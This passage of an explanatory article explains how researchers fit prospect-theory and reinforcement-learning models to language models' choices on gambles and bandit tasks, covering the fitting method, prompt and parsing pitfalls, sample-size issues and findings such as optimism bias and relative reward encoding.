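# Fitting reinforcement-learning and prospect-theory models to language-model choices

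## Treating a language model as a decision-maker with parameters

Psychologists often summarise how people decide by fitting a mathematical model to their choices, and researchers now do the same with language models. A typical question offers the language model a guaranteed £5 or a gamble with a 50% chance of £12 and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble pays £6 on average, so a system that only maximised its expected winnings would take it, while a cautious person might well take the £5. The researcher asks many such questions with different amounts, then looks for the few parameters that best account for all the answers. These parameters describe how quickly extra money adds less value, how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, and how consistently the answers follow the values of the options.

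Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, put questions of this kind to nine chat models, with amounts between £0.20 and £12. In the main condition, each model answered 90 questions in each of 30 runs, or about 2,700 answers in total. A run is one independent series of calls to the same language model, and the analysis treats it as one participant. The largest of their money-based choice models summarises these answers with four numbers. One of them is loss aversion (λ), the factor by which losses count more than equal gains. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine chat models, where 1 means no asymmetry and the classic human estimate is 2.25. Getting from the answers to these estimates takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

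### Two sets of probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software divides the logits by an adjustable sampling temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one token from that distribution. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. An answer such as "Option A" is therefore a random draw, so if "A" has a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2 at the moment of answering, a hundred separate calls with the same prompt should produce roughly eighty As.

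Nothing in this process refers to money or risk. The researcher brings those in with a choice model, which first gives each option a value and then applies a choice rule, the formula that turns the values into the probability of choosing each option. For the £5 question, a simple version of prospect theory gives these values:

V(gamble) = 0.5 × 12^ρ

V(sure) = 5^ρ

The exponent ρ is the curvature. Below 1, each further pound counts for less than the one before. The usual choice rule is the softmax, or logit, rule:

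P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(gamble) − V(sure)]))

β is the inverse temperature, which sets how consistently choices follow the difference in value. At β = 0, each option is chosen half the time. When β is large, the option with the higher value is chosen almost every time. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) uses the same value formulas and choice rule with different symbols, so this approach is fairly standard.

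With the classic human curvature of ρ = 0.88, the gamble is worth 4.45 and the sure £5 is worth 4.12. The rule predicts that the gamble is chosen 58% of the time if β is 1, and 84% of the time if β is 5. The two options tie when ρ is about 0.79, and below that the £5 is the more likely choice. A single answer to this question is therefore weak evidence about whether ρ is above or below 0.79. Answers to many questions that tie at different values of ρ give a narrower estimate.

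Both ρ and β are free parameters, whose values come from fitting the formula to the data. The experimenter chose the £12 and the 50%, so those are not free parameters.

The choice model's probabilities are easy to confuse with the language model's token probabilities, especially because both are calculated with the softmax formula. The network actually computes the logits that determine its token probabilities, but the values in the choice model are the researcher's hypothesis about what drives the answers, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

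### Fitting by hand

Fitting a choice model by maximum likelihood means searching for the parameter values that make the language model's observed answers most probable. For any candidate values, the choice model assigns a probability to each answer the language model gave. The likelihood is the product of those probabilities.

For example, suppose ρ is fixed at 1, so an option's value is its average payout in pounds and β is the only free parameter. The language model answers three questions, taking the sure amount in the first two and the gamble in the third. The candidate values of β are 0.5 and 2.

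| Question | V(gamble) − V(sure) | Answer | Probability of that answer if β = 0.5 | Probability of that answer if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of £12, or a sure £5 | +1 | sure | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| 50% of £8, or a sure £5 | −1 | sure | 0.622 | 0.881 |
| 50% of £10, or a sure £3 | +2 | gamble | 0.731 | 0.982 |
| Likelihood (product of the three) | | | 0.172 | 0.103 |

The data are more likely under β = 0.5 than under β = 2. A β of 2 fits the second and third answers better, but it makes choosing the worse option unlikely, and the model chose the worse option on the first question. Choosing at random would give the data a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is also higher than the probability under β = 2.

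Across all possible values of β, the likelihood is highest at about β = 0.76, where it is 0.178. It is almost as high at β = 0.5 (0.172) and β = 1 (0.173), so three answers determine the parameter only very loosely, even though the procedure returns an exact-looking number. If the first answer had been the gamble, the likelihood would have been 0.762 at β = 2, compared with 0.283 at β = 0.5, and it would have kept rising as β increased, so the search would have found no maximum.

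Real fits differ mainly in scale. A product of 2,700 probabilities of around 0.7 has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point, and a computer rounds it to zero. Analysts therefore maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which peaks at the same parameter values. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), probably the most approachable introduction to this kind of modelling, explains this step. With several parameters there are too many combinations to try them all, so an optimisation program starts from a guess and moves towards better values. It can get stuck at a local maximum, so analysts usually start it from many places and keep the best result. Marks and Vollberg used roughly 5 to 15 random starts for each choice fit.

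In a learning task, the values change as outcomes come in, so the probability of each choice depends on all earlier choices and outcomes. The likelihood is still a product with one factor per choice.

### Where the formulas come from

The learning models descend from work on animals. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, wanted to explain how an animal comes to expect food or a shock after a signal. Their idea was that it learns from surprise, that is, from the gap between what it expected and what came. In the form that Wilson and Collins give for choices between slot machines, the rule is:

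new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to the value. If a machine's value starts at zero and the machine pays out 1 twice in a row, the value rises to 0.1 and then 0.19 when α is 0.1, and to 0.7 and then 0.91 when α is 0.7.

Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list verbal learning, social psychology, human category learning and colour aftereffects among the areas that adopted the rule, which began as a theory of conditioning. The 1972 theory concerned the strength of associations, so later researchers had to add a choice rule to model choices. They also connected it to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about programs that learn from reward, which gives this family of models its present name. Wilson and Collins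 class the original rule as a heuristic, a reasonable way of handling information that would produce the behaviour in question. Its inventors did not derive it from a known mechanism, which bears on the objection that a language model has no such mechanism either.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed an alternative to expected utility theory, under which people judge a gamble by the final wealth it could leave them with and weight each outcome by its probability. Prospect theory replaces final wealth with gains and losses measured from a reference point, and probabilities with decision weights. Its value function flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. The curvature and loss aversion parameters describe these two features, and a third parameter, probability weighting (γ), controls how stated probabilities are converted into decision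 weights.

A later experiment illustrates why Kahneman and Tversky wanted decision weights. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they asked 156 money managers to choose between bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 over most of the range, nothing in a narrow band, and $75,000 above it. The second problem removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index did poorly. Under expected utility theory, a payment common to both options cannot affect the choice, yet 77% now preferred the bet with the $75,000 prize, which suggests that certainty itself carried extra weight. The same article introduced the cumulative version of the theory, which handles any number of outcomes and lets the weights differ between gains and losses. For gambles with two outcomes, it matches the 1979 version if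 gains and losses share one weighting function, so the two versions differ little for most of the gambles that researchers show to language models.

Both families borrow their choice rule. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should stay the same whatever else is on offer. This implies that each option has a positive strength and is chosen with probability equal to its share of the total strength. The softmax rule is the case where the strength is exp(β × V). In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula by assuming that a chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, but that the analyst can't observe part of that utility and treats it as random. If the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule.

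Luce's derivation suggests that a low β means the chooser chooses inconsistently, but McFadden's suggests it can equally mean that the analyst has left something out. Both are possible for a language model, because its answers are random draws and the analyst's value formula may be wrong for it.

### Why researchers apply them to AI systems

An early reason for fitting these models was to compare language models with people. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) systematically applied such measures to 35 language models. Parameters are useful for this comparison because decades of human estimates exist on the same scale, and because two systems with equal scores on a task may have made their choices differently.

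The second motive is to predict what agents will do. Marks and Vollberg point to the trading platform Robinhood, which lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Those customers would want to know in advance how an agent treats a risky position, and a fitted choice model can be used to forecast its choices on gambles nobody has tested. There is some evidence that forecasts of this general kind work, at least within one task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a cognitive model fitted to people and language models predicted held-out choices better than each agent's own choice frequencies did, in all 38 combinations of agent and condition.

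Auditing is similar to prediction, but it serves those who oversee a system, such as a bank or a regulator. They may want to check whether the system takes more risk than its users would accept, or whether an update has changed its appetite for risk. A system that strictly maximises expected returns could also fail this audit because, as Marks and Vollberg note, many users would find some of its bets unacceptable.

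Some object to applying these tools to language models, which have little in common with brains and owe some of their variability to the sampling step. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) report this objection in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* and give two replies. The first is that theories have often been useful before anyone understood the mechanism, as in Boltzmann's statistical physics. The second is that language models already take part in human thinking by shaping what their users believe and choose. The first reply is a decent defence of using the formulas to predict, but it gives much less support to the claim that a language model has a learning rate in the sense that it has a vocabulary size. The second is a reason to study how these systems behave, and would hold even if every fitted parameter were meaningless.

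### The system or the test

A raw count of choices depends on the questions. In the Marks and Vollberg data, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano took the gamble on 99.9% of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and on 0.2% of those where it had the lower. Its overall rate of gambling therefore depended largely on how many trials of each kind it was given. A parameter is supposed to stay the same when the questions change. If ρ is a property of the system, a value estimated from sums under £12 should also predict the answers for other sums and other wordings, and a second researcher with a different list should get about the same number.

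A fitted number can describe the test rather than the system. The £5 question contains no loss, so λ has no effect on the predicted answer. A researcher who fitted λ to a thousand answers to questions of that type would still get a figure that looked like a measurement of loss aversion. Wilson and Collins warn that an optimiser usually returns a random value for a parameter that has no influence on the likelihood.

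Parameters fitted to people's choices can also depend on the task. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) fitted reinforcement-learning models to the choices of 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate for positive outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. Some of the gap probably reflects sensible adaptation, since the better option kept switching in the task with the highest rate. Some may also come from differences between the models, because the one that gave 0.07 had a separate working-memory component that could take over part of the fast learning. Either way, a fitted learning rate describes a person only on a particular task. The parameters for exploration and decision noise were more consistent. A person's value in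 one task helped to predict their value in another, though less well than the method would have allowed.

Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on model access for their two studies, so researchers can usually afford to check whether a language model's parameter stays about the same with a new list of questions.

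## How a model's outputs become choice data

The three answers in the fitting example are already given as "sure" or "gamble". But a language model returns text, so the researcher has to decide how to ask for a choice, how to read the response, and what to do when the response makes no sense. Each of these decisions can change the fitted parameters.

### Writing the prompt

In their gambling study, Marks and Vollberg opened each call with a short instruction that cast the language model as a participant in a decision-making study. They labelled the gamble and the sure amount as Option A and Option B, and made the gamble Option A in exactly half of the 90 questions so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a taste for risk. In questions with a sure win or loss, about half of the sure amounts were within 20% of the gamble's average payout, because choices between options of similar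 value narrow down the parameters most.

Wang and colleagues used a bandit task, a repeated choice between options whose payout rates the player has to discover. In their prompt, a space explorer visits Planet X or Planet Y in search of gold. In one version, X paid out 75% of the time and Y 25%. X also came first in the instructions, and the language models almost always chose it on the first trial, so part of their apparent skill at finding the better planet came from an initial preference for X, not from learning.

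A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in a learning task the researcher's program has to write the earlier trials into each new prompt. Wang and colleagues listed every earlier trip and its outcome, which puts 99 lines of history in the prompt by trial 100. The learning formula assumes a stored value that changes a little after each outcome, but the language model gets the whole record on every trial.

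A prompt about a gamble doesn't have to include a history of earlier trials, and the main condition in Marks and Vollberg didn't. A "memory" condition added the model's own earlier trials and answers to the prompt, and a "joint" condition put all the questions in one prompt and asked for a numbered list of answers. In a second study, about stock trades, they left past choices out of the history so that the model couldn't fall into a betting pattern by following its earlier choices. If a choice formula included only the current amounts, such a pattern would go undetected or be mistaken for a preference.

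### One token or a page of reasoning

Wang and colleagues ended each prompt with "Planet" and limited the reply to one token. Marks and Vollberg allowed their chat models up to 20,000 tokens, enough for long reasoning before the answer.

When a model answers in one token, the only randomness is in sampling that token. If it reasons in writing first, every token of the reasoning is sampled too, and the reasoning has often determined the answer before the model gives it. In that case, the fitted β mostly reflects how often the reasoning reaches the same conclusion.

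*My Answer is C* (2024) compared the answer implied by the first token's probabilities with the answer that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, went on to write. The two often disagreed, and the first-token answer was more sensitive to the format of the prompt. An experiment that forces a model to answer in one token may therefore measure behaviour that the model's users rarely see.

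Reasoning may not give better data, though. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open-weight models, using 32 million simulated responses. Reasoning did not consistently bring the answers closer to those of real respondents. This result may not carry over to gambles with stated odds, because the survey questions concerned political attitudes, while such gambles are partly arithmetic problems, where written reasoning usually helps more.

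### From reply to data table

A parser is code that extracts an answer from a reply. For choices, Marks and Vollberg's parser first looked for a tag marking the choice. If there was no tag, it took the last mention of "Option A" or "Option B". If that was missing too, it took a single letter at the end of the reply. These rules are sensible, but they would record a reply such as "I prefer Option B to Option A" as A.

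The next step turns the letter into a choice, which requires knowing where the gamble stood in that question. The resulting table has one row per answer, as in this invented example:

| Run | Trial | Gamble | Sure amount | Gamble shown as | Reply | Gamble chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% of £12 | £5 | A | "Option A" | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% of £8 | £5 | B | "I would take Option A." | 0 |
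| 2 | 1 | 50% of £10 | £3 | B | "Option B" | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% of £12 | £5 | A | "B" | 0 |

The fitting program uses the amounts and the last column. A table for a learning task instead records the chosen option and the reward, and its rows must stay in order.

### How coding errors become parameters

Suppose a language model always picks the better option, and the options always differ in value by 1. As in the three-answer example, no finite β fits best, so the estimate rises to whatever limit the analyst has set. If the parser reverses one answer in a hundred, the best fit is the β that gives the better option a probability of 0.99, which is ln(99), or about 4.6. With five reversals in a hundred, it is about 2.9. Either estimate would look like an ordinary result for a slightly inconsistent chooser, even though the parser introduced all of the inconsistency.

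Errors on easy questions distort the fit more. At a β of 4.6, a reversed answer to a question where the values differ by 5 has a probability of about one in ten billion, and the optimiser will lower β a lot to raise that probability. If the errors cluster in one kind of question, they can also distort the other parameters. For example, a parser that misread refusals of mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss, as acceptances would make the model look less loss-averse than it is.

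Marks and Vollberg found parsing errors in their rating task, where models scored how good or bad an outcome would feel from −50 to +50. The parser took the last number in each reply. That works for "I would say 25", but xAI's grok-4.3 sometimes gave its rating and then explained it, so the parser picked up an endpoint of the scale, a sum of money or a confidence value. This happened in 25 of 2,400 ratings, and in some of them the sign flipped. A check for out-of-range values would have missed 14 of the 25, because the wrong number was also between −50 and +50. They found the errors by checking the stored replies, and corrected them. Uncorrected, the errors would have affected the curves fitted to the feeling ratings but not the loss aversion estimates, which came from choices.

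Researchers also need a rule for replies with no usable answer. Marks and Vollberg excluded them, which removed 33 ratings and 39 choices from the main data. Wang and colleagues coded any token other than X or Y as a failed choice with a reward of 0 and kept it in the analysis. A learning model fitted to that data updates its values on an outcome that never occurred. For example, if a planet's value is 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.3, one false failure on that planet lowers the value to 0.49. If the language model keeps choosing that planet, the fitted parameters will indicate slow learning or inconsistent choice.

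The rule mattered most for Google's Gemini-2.5 at the highest sampling temperature. The model's rewards on the unequal planets fell to about 50 per 100 trials, from about 74 at the strictest setting, and its fitted β fell to 0.93, while most other estimates were close to 5, the highest value the analysis allowed. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost rewards to invalid outputs, which made up about 2% of answers. That seems too few to explain the drop, because two invalid answers in a hundred can directly remove at most two rewards. The model also switched planets after about half of its losses, so most of the drop probably came from more scattered choices. Wang and colleagues suggest that future models include a separate component for format errors, so that these errors don't affect the estimate of β.

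### What counts as a participant

Psychologists fit parameters to each person because people differ. Marks and Vollberg call each of their 30 runs an "LLM-participant", but all 30 come from the same network with the same settings. Each run's number determined which amounts were shown, in what order, and where the gamble appeared. The only other differences between runs came from random token sampling.

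In their main condition, each call contained one question and no history, so an answer could not influence later answers, even in the same run. Runs in a bandit task are more like participants, because an early lucky trip stays in the prompt and can affect every later choice.

To get a confidence interval, Marks and Vollberg drew 30 runs at random from their 30, with repeats allowed, and refitted the model. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. They state that it covers variation from the choice of stimuli, their order and the sampling of tokens, for one language model name on one date with one set of settings. It does not describe how people vary, or how other language models or later versions would behave.

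This makes very small effects easy to establish. In the stock-trading task with memory, Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.5 had a λ of 1.007, with an interval from 1.002 to 1.029. The difference from 1 is statistically significant, although losses weighed less than 1% more than gains. More runs of the same model would narrow the interval but would provide no information about other models.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that fresh calls with the same prompt may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are. Treating the calls as separate people overstates the sample size and makes the intervals too narrow for any wider claim. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists this error, known as pseudoreplication, as a common failure and asks researchers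 to decide on the unit of analysis before they collect data.

Repeating questions causes a related problem, because a language model that reacts oddly to a particular amount will do so each time the question is asked. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey sampling. The number of answers is divided by 1 + r × (n − 1), where n is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If 90 questions get 30 answers each and the choice model's residuals correlate at only 0.1 within a question, the 2,700 answers carry about as much information as 690 independent ones. Marks and Vollberg reduced this problem by drawing different questions for each run, but every run used the same wording, so their intervals don't include variation due to wording.

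Claims about language models in general need many models, because each model counts as only one case. *GYROval* reports that the usual corrections need about 50 cases, and that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Nine chat models are fewer still, so Marks and Vollberg base their wider conclusions on whether a pattern recurs across models and tasks.

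### Reading the probabilities directly

Much of the expense of repeated runs goes on estimating a probability that the software has already computed. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, propose recording that probability instead of the answer. They look for the pivot token, the first token in a reply that settles the choice, and rescale the probabilities of the valid options at that point so that they add up to 1:

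b(j) = P(j) / (sum of P over all the options)

If "A" has a probability of 0.72, "B" 0.18 and everything else 0.10, then b is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Sun and Zhang call b the "model belief", though the measure doesn't depend on whether the model believes anything.

It is less obvious that b gives the right answer when the model writes something first, because the earlier words differ from run to run and can tilt the choice. The proof is short. Given the words before the pivot token, the chance that the run ends in option j is exactly b(j). The average of b(j) over everything the model might have written is therefore the overall chance of j, and the frequency of sampled choices approaches the same number. The sampled choices get there more slowly because they carry extra noise from the final draw:

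variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b × (1 − b)

Sun and Zhang compared sampled choices with choice probabilities by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies, Pampers and Huggies, or neither. They varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents and asked 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. A logit choice rule fitted to all the sampled choices at 13 of the prices gave a price coefficient of −0.463. To get within 10% of that value with 95% confidence, they needed 93 runs per price with sampled choices and 5 with probabilities. To get within 5%, they needed 383 and 16 runs per price, respectively.

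The estimates differed most with one run per price, averaging −0.468 from probabilities and −8.754 from choices. With so few answers, the choices often switch cleanly from one brand to the other as the price rises. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the gap is probably another result of the likelihood having no maximum.

The saving applies only to the prompts the researcher has written. In the same data, demand for Pampers rose at 35 and 40 cents, perhaps because round numbers are more common in text. Measuring demand more precisely at those prices won't reveal whether the model responds to price or to round numbers. In a bandit task, the program must still sample a choice on each trial to produce an outcome, though the likelihood could use the choice probability instead of a 0 or 1.

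The proof also requires a sampling temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, since other settings change the words that precede the choice. Some providers don't return token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface returns only the top 20, so an unlikely option may be missing. Reasoning models are the hardest case because their reasoning may be hidden, and a reply that weighs both options may have no clear pivot token. When the reasoning already determines the choice, the answer token has a probability close to 1, and b contains little more information than the choice itself.

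Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token probabilities for simulated surveys. They changed the order and labels of the answer options and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, while answers restricted to the valid options scored 0.74. However, they read the probabilities at a fixed position, whether or not the model would have given its answer there, whereas Sun and Zhang read them where the model did give its answer. Anyone who uses the method can easily check it by sampling answers to a few questions many times and comparing their frequencies with b.

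### What others need in order to repeat the study

The same model name can refer to different systems. Marks and Vollberg accessed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenRouter may send requests for the same model to different deployments, or to versions with reduced numerical precision, and it did not report the sampling temperature applied. They collected each study's main data in one day to limit the risk of a change partway through, but nobody can be sure of reaching the same system later. The one base model in their project, Meta's llama-3.1-405b, became unavailable on OpenRouter before the main data collection, so they had to use an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts for that model.

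Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 items that researchers should disclose. Each item needed more than two-thirds of the votes from a panel of 80 experts in the final round. For choice data, the most useful items cover the exact model version and access date, whether calls were separate or part of one conversation, the number of runs, the full prompts and how malformed answers were handled. The GUIDE-LLM template also covers reasoning settings, such as the level of effort.

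Marks and Vollberg completed the checklist, but the checklist alone would not have exposed their parsing error. Full transcripts are an optional item, and the grok-4.3 mistakes were discovered because the original replies had been saved. Lin includes raw outputs in the minimum that a study should report. That is the better standard for anyone fitting parameters, because another researcher can then apply a different parser and see whether the estimates change.

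## Reinforcement-learning models and what their fits report

To fit a learning model, a program replays the recorded choices and rewards in order and works out what value each option would have had before each choice. The simplest version uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule for the values and the softmax rule for the choices. In a two-armed bandit, a bandit task with two slot machines, the Rescorla–Wagner rule updates only the machine just played:

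δ = reward − V(chosen)

new V(chosen) = V(chosen) + α × δ

Here δ is the prediction error.

### Three trials by hand

Suppose machines F and J pay either 1 or 0 and both start with a value of 0.5. The language model plays F and wins, plays F again and loses, then switches to J and wins. The candidate parameters are α = 0.3 and β = 3.

| Trial | V(F) before | V(J) before | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward | δ | Updated value |
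|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | F | 0.50 | 1 | +0.5 | V(F) = 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.5 | F | 0.61 | 0 | −0.65 | V(F) = 0.455 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.5 | J | 0.53 | 1 | +0.5 | V(J) = 0.65 |

The likelihood is the product of the three choice probabilities, about 0.163. If α is 0.7, V(F) rises to 0.85 after the win and falls to 0.255 after the loss, and the likelihood increases to 0.250. The higher learning rate therefore fits these choices better, because the language model stayed after its win and switched after its loss. Counting stays and switches in the table requires no model and is a useful check on the parameters.

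### Good news and bad news

The first extension gives positive and negative prediction errors their own learning rates:

new V(chosen) = V(chosen) + α⁺ × δ if δ is positive

new V(chosen) = V(chosen) + α⁻ × δ if δ is negative

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted this model to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model. The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each, and Claude visited each casino 24 times. Each machine paid half a dollar with a probability of either 25% or 75%, and in two of the casinos both machines had the same probability. They ran the experiment 50 times and fitted each run separately.

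The average estimates were 0.87 for α⁺ and 0.10 for α⁻. Schubert and colleagues compared the models by converting each model's BIC score, which penalises extra parameters, into a probability. The model with two learning rates had an average probability of 0.93. People in the original experiment also learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, but the difference was smaller.

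The two rates describe a player whose estimate of a machine's value changes much more after a win than after a loss. If a win counts as 1 and a machine starts at 0.5, one win raises its value to 0.935, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring the value below 0.5. If the rate were 0.87 for both wins and losses, a single loss would cut the value from 0.935 to 0.12.

Schubert and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, meaning learning from the text of the prompt with no change to the network, has an optimism bias. Their raw measure was regret, the average reward missed by not choosing the better machine. Regret fell from $0.09 on the first trial to $0.05 on the last, so the language model learned something about the machines, but an unbiased learner could have improved as much. The rate of switching after losses would be a more direct test of the bias, since the fitted player should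 keep choosing a machine that has paid before, even after several losses.

Coda-Forno and colleagues included a nearly identical casino task in CogBench and ran it ten times per language model. They took the learning rate from the single-rate model and defined optimism bias as α⁺ − α⁻, which would be 0.77 for the Claude estimates above. Among the seven well-known language models they discuss in most detail, high learning rates were common, and all but Google's text-bison had a strong optimism bias. They took this as a sign that language models have strong built-in biases. Their definition gives every language model an optimism score, even if a second learning rate doesn't improve the fit.

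Simpler measures from another CogBench task give some support. The task shows the language model four payouts from two machines, then lets it choose a machine. When three of the payouts came from one machine and one from the other, choosing the less familiar machine counts as exploration. Almost all of the seven language models earned more than people did, yet they explored little. This is consistent with settling early on a machine that has paid out, although little exploration could also have other causes.

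### When the other machine's payout is visible

Some tasks also show what the unchosen machine would have paid. The model can then update both values, which would take four learning rates. Schubert and colleagues ran such a task 24 times, with 16 blocks of 40 trials per run, half of them showing both payouts. For the chosen machine, good news again counted for more. For the unchosen machine, bad news did. Both tendencies favour the choice already made, so they merged the four rates into one for confirming outcomes and one for disconfirming outcomes:

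new V(chosen) = V(chosen) + α_con × δ if δ is positive, or + α_dis × δ if δ is negative

new V(unchosen) = V(unchosen) + α_dis × δ if δ is positive, or + α_con × δ if δ is negative

Suppose α_con is 0.5, α_dis is 0.17 and both machines start at a value of 0.5. The chosen machine pays 1 and the other would have paid 0, so their values become 0.75 and 0.25. If the player chooses the same machine again and the payouts reverse, the values become 0.62 and 0.38. Each machine has now had one payout of 1 and one of 0, but the player still values the chosen one well above the other. The model with two learning rates fitted better than the one with four, with an average probability of 0.92.

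A third experiment added trials in which someone else played a machine and the prompt reported the result. After the language model's own choices, α⁺ was 0.35 and α⁻ was 0.08. For the other player's trials, a single learning rate was enough. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the asymmetry depends on the prompt implying that the language model made the choice. However, a tendency to repeat its own choices could produce similar estimates, and none of the models they compared had a term for repetition. The fall in α⁺ from 0.87 to 0.35 also shows that estimates for one language model can differ greatly between tasks.

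Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformer networks from scratch to earn as much as possible on these tasks. The networks outperformed Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates showed the same asymmetries. They suggest that the asymmetry may be a sensible strategy for these tasks, but leave open whether it would persist in tasks where it reduces earnings and whether some other process produces the pattern.

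The results for the trained networks may have a more mundane explanation. When payout rates are fixed, a good learner gives each new outcome less weight as evidence builds up. A model with constant learning rates can't do that, so it may fit such a learner best by largely ignoring losses.

### Rewards compared with their neighbours

The reinforcement-learning models described so far give a reward of $18 the same value wherever it comes from. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) asked whether language models instead value a reward relative to the alternative offered with it. They took five bandit tasks from human studies and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all now several generations old. They used two prompt designs and ran each combination of task, model and prompt 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. Like the other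 two 2024 studies, theirs set the sampling temperature to zero, so runs differed mainly in their random payouts and labels.

During training, each machine always appeared with the same other machine or machines, and the prompt listed what all of them paid. A transfer test then offered every possible pairing without showing any new payouts. In one task, the machines paid averages of $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, and so on up to $33 and $36. A player who had learned only which machine paid more in each pair would choose the $18 machine over the $21 one.

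The model mixes the two ways of valuing a reward before the usual update:

v = (1 − ω) × x_abs + ω × x_rel

x_abs is the reward's position, from 0 to 1, within the range of all rewards so far. x_rel is its position within the current trial, so with two machines the better payout gets 1 and the worse gets 0. If all rewards lie between $15 and $36, x_abs is 0.14 for an $18 reward and 0.29 for a $21 reward. Ignoring random variation in the payouts, the two machines tie when ω is 0.125. Above that, the model prefers the worse machine.

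Hayes and colleagues compared eight models, which had either absolute or partly relative rewards, one or two learning rates, and one or two values of β. They fitted each model to the pooled choices of 30 runs and ranked the models by BIC. Models with partly relative rewards ranked first more often than models with absolute rewards in four of the five tasks. The average ω was 0.13 with a neutral prompt and 0.26 with a prompt that stated how the payouts compared. The learning rates showed the confirmation pattern, with α_con near 0.5 and α_dis below 0.2.

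The transfer test supports the main conclusion without any of this modelling. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine with the better record against its training partners, averaged over the four language models. The benchmark is a player who always picks the machine with the higher average payout.

| Rewards in the task | Benchmark | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
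|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of €0.10 or €1 | 62.5% | 64.3% | 77.6% |
| One point or nothing | 75.0% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Averages from $15 to $36 | 62.5% | 72.1% | 92.6% |
| Averages from $14 to $86, in pairs and threes | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Payouts where the usual winner may have the lower average | 50.0% | 57.7% | 72.1% |

The excess over the benchmark was statistically significant in two tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with the comparisons. The comparisons also raised accuracy in training from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%. Relative values would produce this trade-off, because they improve choices within familiar pairs but worsen them when the options are paired differently.

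The raw choices and the model comparison disagree in two tasks. In the task with averages from $14 to $86, the models with relative encoding usually won, but the raw choices never exceeded the benchmark. That benchmark was 96.9%, so the test was unlikely to find an excess. In the one-point task, the raw choices slightly exceeded the benchmark with comparisons in the prompt, yet absolute encoding did better in the model comparison. Hayes and colleagues offer a likely reason. A model with absolute rewards can reproduce some of the excess, though it could not reproduce all of it, if α_con is larger than α_dis, because it then tends to repeat earlier choices, which usually went to the winner of the pair.

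The average β fell from 20.2 in training to 11.3 in the transfer test. Their suggestion that this might be read as a kind of forgetting is less convincing, because the full list of payouts was still in the prompt. Unfamiliar pairings may have been harder to judge.

They also ran the $15 to $36 task on gemma-7b, a model without chat or instruction training. It chose the machine with the better relative record 61% of the time with the neutral prompt and 91% with comparisons. Between the two prompts, the share of units in its last hidden layer that tracked differences in relative value rose from 3% to 72%. Choice data alone can't provide this evidence from inside the network, but we would expect a network to represent comparisons written out in its prompt.

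### Repetition and forgetting

Perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its outcome, enters through the softmax rule, where P(a) is the probability of choosing option a:

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × V(a) + κ × R(a))

R(a) is 1 for the option chosen on the previous trial and 0 for the others. If two options have equal values and κ is 1, the model repeats its last choice 73% of the time. Hayes and colleagues used a term of the same form for the machine listed first in the prompt. Their average estimate of 1.18 means that the first machine got 76% of the choices when values were equal.

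Decay lets the value of an unchosen option shrink:

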